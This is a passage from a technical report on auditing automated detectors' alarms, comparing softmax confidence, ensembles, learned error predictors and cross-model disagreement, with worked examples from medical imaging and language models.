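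A second threshold can be useful even when the argument holds. The maker of a commercial product may have set its threshold for hospitals with more haemorrhages or younger patients, and a buyer who can see the scores can choose a more suitable one. This adjusts the detector but provides no new evidence about any particular alarm.

### Why confidence is hard to beat

The score is still practical to use because the detector has already computed it, so it needs no second model or extra running time. The detector's owner needs labelled cases only to choose the threshold. Many of the more elaborate measures have not outperformed the score by enough to justify the extra resources they need.

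*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research fields that had mostly tested their ideas separately. The methods included the maximum softmax probability, other summaries of the same output, repeated runs of one network and networks trained to estimate confidence. The researchers tested them on six image collections, using both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design. Some test images resembled the training images, while others were corrupted, came from new settings or showed classes the network had never learned.

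Their measure was the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds. It rewards a method both for making fewer errors and for giving errors low confidence. These are some of the results for convolutional networks, where lower is better:

| Confidence measure | Wildlife photos, same cameras | Wildlife photos, new cameras | Tissue images, same hospitals | Tissue images, new hospital |
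|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Average of 50 runs | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet, trained to estimate confidence | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 13.2% |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The best choice for a particular detector may still differ. In the table, ConfidNet was much worse on wildlife images but better on tissue images, which are closer to the work of a medical detector. A detector's owner has good reason to start with softmax confidence and replace it only with a method that does better on their own cases.

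A numerical fault had also made the baseline look worse than it was in some comparisons. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round its softmax probability to exactly 1, and cases tied at 1 can't be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of one vision transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUC for finding its errors from 86% to 95% without changing the network. An owner whose detector reports many scores of exactly 1 could recover some of the lost ranking from the logits, if the product makes them available.

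### Repeated runs and ensembles

Running a model several times can show how much its answers vary, which a single score does not. If they vary a lot, the prediction may be unreliable. The 50 runs in the table used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units in each run.

This technique has had mixed results. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variation between runs as a measure of doubt. When their ImageNet network answered 60% of cases, more than 20% of its answers were wrong, compared with 10% when they used the softmax score from an ordinary run. Averaging the softmax scores did better in many of the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. But in one test, which used a vision transformer on tissue images from a new hospital, the average error among accepted cases was 30.4% with 50 runs, compared with 6.3% with one.

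Deep ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained copies of one network, have performed better. Rabanser and Papernot compared ensembles of five networks with the ordinary softmax score, temperature scaling and a method that relabels uncertain cases during training. On photographs in 100 classes, the ensemble came closest to the ideal order for all three network designs they tried. Temperature scaling improved calibration but brought the order only slightly closer to the ideal.

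The argument about thresholds doesn't apply to ensembles, because their average depends on more than one network's score. Two alarms that both score 0.93 on the first network may average 0.95 and 0.60 across all five. Using five networks takes about five times as much computation, and the owner needs either the training data or extra networks from the maker. The networks also learn from the same examples and labels, so they are likely to share many errors. Comparing models that different teams built separately can reduce that overlap.

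### Confident errors that the score misses

A single network also contains information that its confidence leaves out. Before computing the logits, the network represents an image as a list of numbers called features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that softmax confidence reduces all of these features to one number. In one of their networks, which uses 768 features, small changes to the features at any given image affect the confidence along only one direction and leave it almost unchanged along the other 767 perpendicular directions. An image can therefore be very unusual for its predicted class and still receive high confidence.

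Their method, CANARY, looks for such images without training another model. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the features of training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It removes the directions in which these features vary most, typically 512 of them, because the softmax score already reflects most of what they reveal about errors.
3. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. A long distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
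4. It converts the softmax score and the distance into percentiles, *m* and *r*, using correctly classified validation images, and combines them.

The combined score is

*S* = *w* × ln *m* + (1 − *w*) × ln *r*

where higher values mean that the prediction is more likely to be right. Shin and Kim chose the weight *w* on ordinary validation images, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 in their main tests. The softmax score therefore still dominated the result.

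They tested CANARY on five networks and 77 difficult versions of ImageNet, making 385 comparisons. Of these versions, 75 used artificial corruptions at different strengths, and the other two contained naturally confusing photographs and artistic renditions of objects. On a measure that corrects for each network's accuracy, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 comparisons. By AUC it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

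CANARY is therefore a safe addition, but usually a small one:

| Network | AUC of softmax confidence | AUC of CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY orders about one more correctly on the first network and about nine more on the last. The gains were largest where softmax confidence was weakest, and larger on natural images than on artificial corruptions. The study also supports the earlier finding that the baseline is hard to beat. On ViT-B/16, plain softmax confidence did better than all 18 other existing methods Shin and Kim tried.

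Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, improved the AUC of the distance measure by 5.6 percentage points when the measure was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. They explain that the gain shrank because the softmax score already contained most of the same information.

CANARY cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class. If a calcium deposit has the same features as a real bleed, CANARY will find it close to past bleeds and support the false alarm. Shin and Kim tested classifiers with 100 or 1,000 classes, not yes-or-no detectors, and left medical images to future work. The method also requires the network's internal features and training images, which the buyer of a closed product does not normally have.

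### Confidence in language models

A language model can also work as a detector, for example by answering whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Its owner can measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words, or tokens, in its answer. The owner can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

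A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli in which small models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It notes that measures based on token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) tested the stated confidence of an 11-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and conversational questions, and found AUCs of 0.50 to 0.62, where 0.50 is chance. A version of the model trained to predict errors reached 0.69 to 0.95.

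The problem persists in larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. It scored each model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right.

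Token probabilities are more informative in some settings but can mislead in others. Mavi and colleagues tested a measure based on them, and its AUC ranged from 0.85, when they scored each answer in a conversation separately, to 0.40, when they scored each step of a mathematics problem. An AUC below 0.50 means that errors tended to receive higher confidence than correct answers, which breaks the same assumption as the reversal Althoubi found. They suggest that results from a calculator tool distorted the probabilities by changing the text of the model's answers.

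Agreement among repeated answers uses the model's randomness as evidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one claim count together. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, a simple version of their measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

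To borrow an example from Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, suppose a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris four times and in Rome once. The entropy is 0.50, which indicates some doubt. If the model answers "Rome" all five times, the entropy is zero, the same as for five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

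In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four language models, sampled 15 more answers to each question and separated the errors that every sample repeated from those that varied. For one 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the AUC of semantic entropy was 0.88 for detecting varying errors but 0.46 for repeated ones. The AUC of token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

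Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. In all ten of Althoubi's tests, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the chance was 51% instead of 38%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, reducing the share of questions they got wrong at least about half the time by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall results. Althoubi then tried giving more weight to the more confident answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test did better than a simple majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons.

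Agreement has a further weakness in a yes-or-no detector, because every false alarm is the same answer, "yes", whereas wrong answers to an open question can differ from each other. Asking a model ten times whether some code is flawed therefore only estimates how often it answers "yes". If the model answers without reasoning first, the probability of the token "yes" gives much the same number in a single run. If it reasons first, repeated runs average over different chains of reasoning and may rank the alarms differently. In either case, harmless code that the model misreads every time will have the highest possible share of "yes" answers.

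## Training a second model on the detector's mistakes

A detector that mistakes calcium deposits for blood may do so with high confidence every time, in which case its score gives no warning. But the mistakes follow a pattern, and a second model can learn that pattern from alarms that experts have already checked. The method has five steps:

1. The owner runs the detector on labelled cases that it did not see in training.
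2. Each prediction gets a mark, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To audit alarms, the owner needs only the marks for alarms.
3. A second model, the error predictor, learns to predict the mark.
4. The owner chooses a threshold for the error predictor on other labelled cases, weighing wrong dismissals against the false alarms it catches.
5. For each new alarm, the error predictor estimates the chance that the alarm is true, and the owner dismisses or postpones those below the threshold.

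The first step leaves out the detector's training cases because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. An owner who can retrain the detector can reuse these cases by making out-of-fold predictions. *PRISM* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026), which describes a system that checks predictions of cricket results, recommends this method. The owner splits the cases into several parts, trains a copy of the detector on all but one, and records the copy's mistakes on the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every case a realistic mark.

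### What the error predictor can see

The detector's output probabilities are the easiest input to obtain, but a yes-or-no detector produces only one number per alarm, and an error predictor given only that number usually just applies another threshold to it. A detector with many classes provides more information. For example, a score of 60% for melanoma and 40% for a harmless mole suggests a false alarm more strongly than 60% for melanoma and 40% for a different skin cancer.

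Internal features contain more information than the score, but they may reveal more about how hard a case is than about whether a particular model got it wrong. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tested this with models that draw a box around an object in an image. Given two models, one right and one wrong, a linear probe trained on 2,000 items labelled for correctness identified the wrong one 56.5% of the time. The models' own probabilities did so 52.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A method that compares a model's behaviour with a prediction of that behaviour reached 63.4%.

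The second model can take the raw image or text as input even when the detector's internals are inaccessible. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) describes an error predictor that receives only the image and learns from the detector's right and wrong answers on a held-out set. It needs no access to the detector's design and can run before the detector does. The drawback of using raw input is that the second model has to learn from the labelled cases which parts of an image or text matter.

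A shorter description of each case can make the second model easier to train. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), one error predictor for language models uses 18 ratings of what a task demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, while another reads the full text. Research on language models often calls such a predictor an assessor. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts another system's scores.

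### A gatekeeper that reads only the output probabilities

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested an error predictor on three image classifiers, which identified cat and dog breeds, types of skin lesion and grades of prostate tissue. The predictor, called a "gatekeeper", used the classifier's output probabilities to flag answers that were probably wrong. It was built from gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

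They compared it with a rule that flagged every answer with below-average confidence. The paper reports precision and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of errors found, so the share found can be calculated:

| Images | Precision of gatekeeper's flags | Precision of confidence rule's flags | Errors found by gatekeeper | Errors found by confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 62% | 51% | 28% | 76% |
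| Skin lesions | 67% | 45% | 39% | 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 49% | 48% | 10% | 54% |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates present the higher precision as an advantage, because a wrong flag can spoil a correct answer. But the gatekeeper also found far fewer errors, and a stricter confidence rule would probably also have raised precision while finding fewer errors. Testing whether the trees learned anything that confidence leaves out would require comparing the two methods at the same number of flagged answers. The researchers also trained the gatekeeper on the classifier's outputs for images the classifier had been trained on, which may be one reason the gatekeeper found so few errors on new images.

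After the gatekeeper flagged an answer, a second set of trees predicted whether the error was serious, such as calling a benign lesion malignant. If they predicted a serious error, the system switched to the most probable class on the other side of the benign/malignant boundary. On 1,512 skin images, this reduced serious errors from 220 to 145. False alarms fell from 153 to 75, while missed cancers rose from 67 to 70. That is 26 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115, while false alarms barely changed, from 55 to 52.

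### Correcting the score instead of replacing it

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, start from the classifier's confidence and learn only how to correct it. Their method, RED, subtracts the confidence *c* from the mark, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.93 therefore has a residual of −0.93, and a right one has a residual of 0.07. A Gaussian process, which makes predictions from similar past cases and estimates its own uncertainty, learns to predict the residual *r* for new cases:

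corrected score = *c* + *r*

RED measures similarity using both the raw data and the output probabilities. If a new alarm with a confidence of 0.93 resembles many past false alarms, the predicted residual might be −0.6 and the corrected score 0.33. Two alarms with the same confidence can therefore receive different scores. If a case resembles nothing in the training data, the predicted residual is close to zero and the score stays near the original confidence.

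Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets from a public repository, with ten runs on each. Their main measure was average precision at finding errors. RED was significantly better than plain softmax confidence on 87 datasets, not significantly different on 35, and worse on none. It was better on 61 and worse on one by AUC. Two neural networks trained to estimate whether a prediction was right, ConfidNet and Introspection-Net, ranked well below plain confidence on average. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and correcting the confidence score appears safer than discarding it.

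The gains on photographs were small. Average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network that sorted photographs into ten classes, and from 71.8% to 73.4% for another that used 100 classes. In these tests RED received the network's logits but not the photographs, so it had less new information.

### A mentor that studies the images

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) gave the error predictor the images themselves. They call the error predictor the "mentor" and the classifier it evaluates the "mentee". The mentor learns both to reproduce the mentee's output for each image and to predict whether the mentee's answer is right. Its predictions of whether the mentee was right were less accurate when it wasn't also trained to reproduce the mentee's output.

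The researchers trained mentors on three kinds of error. Some came from ordinary images, some from images with noise, blur, spatter or oversaturated colours, and some from adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to fool the mentee. Mentors trained on adversarial errors were the best at predicting errors of all kinds. On photographs in ten classes, a mentor trained on one type of attack averaged 74.3% across nine sources of error, and one trained on all nine averaged 78.4%. These scores give equal weight to the mentor's accuracy on the mentee's right answers and on its wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%.

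Han and Zhang explain that a small adversarial change moves an image just across the boundary between two classes, so the mentor can learn from the resulting errors where the mentee's boundaries lie. Larger changes were less informative, and the mentor's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.7% when the researchers made the attack eight times as strong. An owner whose model makes few natural errors could use attacks to produce more, but the attacks in this study required access to the mentee's parameters.

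Their best mentor averaged 70.4% on ImageNet, compared with 65.1% for a rule that trusted any answer with a confidence above 0.7. The results by type of image are less favourable to the mentor:

| ImageNet test images | Mentor | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Blurred | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Oversaturated | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| Attacked with PGD | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Attacked with PIFGSM | 75.4% | 53.6% |

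The confidence rule did better than the mentor on six of the nine sources, including ordinary images and all four kinds of corruption. The mentor's higher average came from three of the four attacks, which had made the mentee confidently wrong. An owner whose false alarms have natural causes would have done better with the confidence rule on these images.

On ordinary images of tissue from colorectal cancer, however, the mentor reached 88.5%, and the best of three confidence thresholds reached 72.5%. The researchers had not tuned those thresholds to the tissue images, so the gap may overstate the mentor's advantage. Even so, an error predictor that does worse than confidence thresholds on one kind of image may do better on another.

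### Predicting a language model's errors from its input

A language model's reaction to its input can also help to predict errors. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, asked models whether phrases in a sentence were literal or figurative. For each token of the sentence they calculated the surprisal, which is high when the model considered the token unlikely given the text before it:

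surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding text)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. They combined surprisal with measures of how uncertain the model was about the next token and how much each token helped to predict the one after it. A small neural network then predicted from these features whether the model would answer wrongly. These are its F1 scores on a dataset of idioms:

| Language model | Average log probability only | Features of the whole sentence | Features of the idiom and its context added |
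|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 85.3% | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0% | 27.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0% | 5.7% | 27.6% |

The features helped with the larger models, but most of the largest one's errors were still hard to predict. The best results also required annotations showing where the idiom was, which the owner of a detector would rarely have.

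The high scores for the smallest model are less impressive than they look, because when a model is usually wrong, an error predictor can get a high F1 by calling every answer wrong. On another of the five datasets, three simple baselines and the whole-sentence features all scored 98.9% for this model. Calling every answer wrong would give that score if the model erred on about 98% of the questions.

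### How many labelled alarms are enough

An error predictor needs examples of both right and wrong predictions. RED cannot learn from a classifier that made no mistakes on the labelled data, so Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving data that contain at least one mistake. Some of the small language models that Mi and colleagues used got every question wrong, which left no correct predictions to learn from. A few mistakes can be enough. RED's improvement over plain confidence was largest when it had few mistakes to learn from or the classifier was very accurate.

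When a detector looks for rare positives, true alarms are usually scarcer than false ones. The example detector produces 4,950 false alarms but only 900 true ones. Its owner can therefore learn what false alarms look like long before having enough true alarms to measure how often the second model wrongly dismisses them.

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, show how the number of labels limits what an owner can promise. Suppose the error predictor rejects a share *a* of *M* true alarms in a labelled sample that played no part in its training. By their formula, the chance that it rejects a new true alarm is no more than the smallest value that the following expression takes for any *ε* between 0 and 1:

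*a* + *ε* + 2 exp(−2*Mε*²)

If the error predictor rejects 5% of the true alarms in the sample, the formula gives these limits:

| True alarms in the sample | Alarms to label at 15.4% precision | Limit on wrong dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 6,500 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 65,000 | 7% |

The limits are cautious because they hold for any distribution of scores, and the actual rate will often be closer to 5%. They still show why a small trial can't establish that dismissal is safe. The Danish haemorrhage study had only 55 true alarms, so this formula would give a limit of about 27%.

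### Leakage between training and test alarms

An error predictor can appear excellent if it is tested on alarms from its training data. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018), Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues trained simple filters on about 90% of roughly 800 false alarms from a pedestrian detector. The filters performed nearly perfectly on those false alarms but improved precision only slightly on the remaining 10%.

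Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, found this problem in research on FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for patterns that may indicate bugs. Earlier studies had trained models to separate its true alarms from its false ones, with AUCs as high as 99.5%. Kang and colleagues reproduced the strong results on nine software projects and then found two faults:

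- Five of the 23 inputs measured how many warnings in the same file, package or category were real, and their calculation had let in the answers that the model was supposed to predict.
- Most of the test warnings were also in the training data, because the two sets came from versions of the same software a few months apart. Removing the duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. One project went from 786 to 4.

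With both faults corrected, the model did not do substantially better than a rule that called every warning real. The labels were also unreliable. Earlier studies had labeled a warning real if it had disappeared from the code two years later, but human reviewers disagreed with some of these labels, and using a different interval changed some of them. Learned classifiers also failed on code from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which a later section covers.

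To prevent leakage, the owner has to keep related alarms together. Two scans of one patient should both be in the training data or both in the test data, and so should two versions of the same program. Swarup and Hiremath keep all the data from a cricket match together and test on later seasons than they train on. Testing on later data also gives a better idea of how the error predictor will perform once the owner starts using it.

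### When the cases or the detector change

A new scanner or a different group of patients can produce false alarms unlike any in the error predictor's training data. The mentor trained by Han and Zhang scored 73.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but about 62% on sketches and artistic renditions. Oversaturated colours reduced its accuracy on tissue images from 88.5% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. *PredictaBoard* (2025) includes this kind of test for language models. It trains error predictors on one set of questions and also tests them on another.

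RED has some protection against such changes because its corrections shrink on unfamiliar cases. Its uncertainty estimate was also better than softmax confidence at identifying artificial cases unlike the training data on 101 of the 125 datasets. An owner could send alarms with high uncertainty to a reviewer instead of letting the error predictor dismiss them.

An error predictor can also become outdated when the detector is updated. Suppose it has learned to reject alarms near calcium deposits, and the maker then releases a version of the detector that no longer confuses calcium with blood. The remaining alarms near calcium are now more likely to be real haemorrhages, but the old error predictor will still reject them, so improving the detector would increase the number of wrong dismissals.

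Some of what an error predictor learns carries over to a different model. Han and Zhang tested 324 mentors on a mentee with a different architecture from the one they had studied, and most were about as accurate as before. The best mentor had studied a convolutional network. On ordinary photographs, it recognised 78.7% of the errors that this network shared with a vision transformer and 76.5% of the errors that only the transformer made, so it had evidently learned which images are difficult in general. But both mentees had trained on the same photographs, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an error predictor would work after an update that uses new data. After any update, the owner should run the new version on labelled cases and measure wrong dismissals again before dismissing more alarms.

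### Why not improve the detector instead?

The labels that train an error predictor could also train a better detector, as Evidently AI recommends. The gatekeeper study allows a direct comparison of the two approaches on images of skin lesions. The original classifier, which chose among seven types of lesion, distinguished benign from malignant correctly in 85.5% of images. Adding the gatekeeper and the correction step raised this to 90.4%. But when Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the same kind of network to answer only "benign or malignant", it reached 89.4% without an error predictor. The simpler detector achieved about four fifths of the improvement and fell short of the full system by about 15 images out of 1,512.

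The buyer of a closed commercial product cannot retrain the detector, but can still train an error predictor on its alarms. For an owner who can retrain it, doing so may be slow or expensive. In the pedestrian experiment, preparing the data took about 24 seconds on a laptop and building the filters took at most 24 milliseconds. Retraining would have taken several minutes for the small detector and hours for the larger network that checked its alarms.

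A separate error predictor also lets users of the same detector choose how much evidence they need to dismiss an alarm. An emergency department could require very strong evidence, while a research group searching old scans could accept less. Both would keep the detector's original alarms for comparison and could switch the error predictor off if it did badly. Retraining the detector instead changes it for every user and removes the original alarms as a comparison.

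An owner can both retrain the detector and train a second model to predict its errors. But once the detector has trained on a set of alarms, its mistakes on them no longer represent its mistakes on new cases. The owner should therefore retrain the detector first, then train the error predictor on out-of-fold predictions or newly labelled alarms.

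## Comparing the detector with independently trained models

An error predictor needs a record of the detector's past mistakes, which the buyer of a new product does not have. The buyer can instead run other models on the same case and see whether they give the same answer. This requires only the case and the detector's answer, so it works without access to the detector's internal features or training data.

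### What a disagreement reveals

If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Suppose the detector and a second model each err on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. Then both err on the same 1% of cases, the detector alone errs on 9%, and the second model alone errs on 9%. The models disagree on nine tenths of the detector's errors, but the detector is right in half of all disagreements.

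If the second model is less accurate, more of the disagreements are its own mistakes. For example, if the detector errs on 10% of cases and the second model independently errs on 20%, the detector is wrong in only 8 of every 26 disagreements. Comparing the models also reveals fewer errors if they tend to err on the same cases. If each model errs on 10% of all cases, and they err together on 6%, their disagreements reveal only 40% of each model's errors.

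### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

The Stanford auditor, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, uses five separately trained networks. Fang and colleagues described it in a preprint in May 2025 and in a peer-reviewed paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that October. According to the preprint, the five networks had different architectures and were trained on 18,370 head scans from a public competition, about 41% of which showed a haemorrhage. The detector's maker does not disclose its training data, so the detector could have been trained on some of the same scans.

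Each network gives its own yes-or-no answer, and the number that match the detector's answer is the level of agreement. With advice from radiologists, the team used these levels to sort predictions into three groups:

| Detector's prediction | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No alarm | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

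The audit flags an alarm as doubtful when most of the five networks contradict it, but flags a negative prediction only when all five do. The team chose these thresholds based on the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. The stricter rule for negatives also limits the number of flags on correct predictions, since most predictions are negative.

The main test used 2,919 scans from Stanford and a detector cleared by the FDA:

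| Outcome of the detector's prediction | All five agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | 632 | 151 |
| Correct negative | 847 | 697 |
| **All correct predictions** | **1,479** | **848** |
| False alarm | 21 | 39 |
| Missed case | 117 | 415 |
| **All wrong predictions** | **138** | **454** |

The preprint labels its counts "positive" and "negative". In the table, these are taken to be the detector's predictions, because that is the only reading in which the totals match the 1,315 scans with a haemorrhage and the 1,604 without.

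All five networks agreed with 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or about 23%. Most of the errors were missed cases, because the detector found only 60% of the haemorrhages in this set. All five networks agreed with a higher share of the 60 false alarms, 35%, but with so few false alarms, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half.

Agreement still provided useful evidence. Only 3% of the alarms that all five networks supported were false, compared with 21% of the others. But 45% of the test scans showed a haemorrhage, far more than in most hospital departments. If only 5% of scans showed one, the same error rates would make about a third of the fully supported alarms and four fifths of the others false.

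Fang and colleagues found that the errors repeated by all five networks mostly involved very subtle haemorrhages and features that closely resembled blood. They also analysed 281 scans that radiologists had annotated in detail. In scans with a haemorrhage, its volume was the strongest predictor of full agreement. Calcium deposits, tumours and other features that look like blood lowered agreement in scans without a haemorrhage, so disagreement can help an auditor find false alarms.

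### Gains and mistaken flags at different base rates

Fang and colleagues then estimated the effect of having a radiologist review every prediction in the decreased-confidence group and correct all the errors. They resampled the scans to produce base rates of 30%, 15% and 5%, and compared the relative rise in accuracy with the rate of mistaken flags (flags on correct predictions).

| Prediction and base rate | Reported gain in accuracy | Reported mistaken flags | Errors flagged per 10,000 scans | Correct predictions flagged per 10,000 scans |
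|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 84 | 89 |
| Alarm, 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 98 | 45 |
| Alarm, 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 113 | 14 |
| No alarm, 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 229 | 110 |
| No alarm, 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 115 | 130 |
| No alarm, 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 37 | 140 |

Going by its reported percentages, the preprint finds a net benefit for alarms at all three base rates, but for negatives only at 30%. For negatives, the mistaken flags were about equal to the gain at 15% and more than three times the gain at 5%.

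The two reported percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on alarms alone or on negatives alone, while the rates of mistaken flags are consistent with each other only if they are shares of all scans. The last two columns of the table convert both percentages into approximate counts. By these counts, the system flagged about 32% of false alarms and 5% of true ones at every base rate.

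Judged by these counts, the results for alarms look weaker at high base rates, and the results for negatives look better at low ones. At a base rate of 30%, the system wrongly flags about one true alarm for each false alarm it catches. At 5%, a radiologist would reread about four correct negatives for each missed haemorrhage found. Many hospitals would accept four extra readings to find a haemorrhage, and the preprint treats this as a loss only because it gives a mistaken flag the same weight as an error by the detector.

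At a base rate of 5%, deleting the doubtful alarms instead of sending them to a radiologist would remove 113 false alarms and 14 true ones. That would be worthwhile only if missing a haemorrhage were less than about eight times as bad as handling a false alarm.

A hospital building such an auditor needs labelled scans to train it, but not a record of the detector's mistakes. Performance generally improved with more training scans, up to about 10,000, and with more networks, up to four or five. However, in a comparison of network sizes at a base rate of 5%, an ensemble of small networks trained on only 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the full training set's 41% base rate. In their 2026 policy brief, they add that the system's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented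 some groups or differed from the test population.

### Comparing a classifier with a corrected version of itself

Separately trained networks can all learn the same misleading pattern. If most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, a classifier may partly rely on the background and raise a false alarm for a land bird beside a lake. Other networks trained on those photographs are likely to do the same. Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, therefore compare the classifier with a version of itself that learns from written descriptions of what each class looks like. The method has four steps:

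1. The language model GPT-3 lists visual attributes of each class, such as whiskers and pointed ears for a cat.
2. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns each attribute into a list of numbers that a computer can compare with an image.
3. A second network, with almost the same architecture as the classifier, takes the classifier's early features as input. It learns from labelled images to place each image close to the attributes of its correct class.
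4. For each new image, the method compares the output probabilities of the two networks and marks the classifier's prediction as doubtful if they differ too much.

Subramanyam and colleagues compared this with the entropy of the classifier's own output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes:

| Images | Errors found by entropy | Errors found by DECIDER | Correct predictions accepted by entropy | Correct predictions accepted by DECIDER |
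|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with misleading backgrounds | 49% | 53% | 80% | 83% |
| Hair colour, linked to gender in training | 42% | 54% | 96% | 97% |
| Cats and dogs, with few cats in training | 42% | 60% | 92% | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 69% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| The same photographs, corrupted | 78% | 85% | 62% | 54% |

On the first three sets, where the training data were biased or unbalanced, DECIDER found more errors and accepted more correct predictions. On the other two, it found more errors but also flagged more correct predictions as errors, so much of the difference could come from a stricter threshold. DECIDER still scored slightly better on a measure that combines both kinds of mistake, with 0.53 against 0.51 for the ordinary photographs.

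DECIDER also did better than disagreement within a deep ensemble of five classifiers. Using CLIP itself as the second model worked poorly. Subramanyam and colleagues explain that CLIP's features can differ so much from the classifier's that disagreement between them reveals little about the classifier's errors. A second model that is too similar to the classifier can also be uninformative.

The comparison can also suggest why a prediction is wrong. The method adjusts the weight of each attribute until the second network gives the same answer as the classifier. If it has to reduce the weight of "thin whiskers" to make the second network label a cat as a dog, as the classifier did, the classifier probably gave whiskers too little weight.

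The results depend on good descriptions. On the bird images, one variant of the method found 60% of errors, but removing five relevant attributes per class reduced this to 49%, about the same as entropy. DECIDER also needs the classifier's early features, so it suits a developer auditing their own model but not the buyer of a closed product.

### A second language model's probability for the answer

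For written answers, an owner can measure disagreement without asking the second model to write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second language model the question together with the first model's answer. They then calculate how improbable that answer is according to the second model. If the answer has *T* tokens, and the second model assigns probability *p*ₜ to token *t* given everything before it, then

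cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

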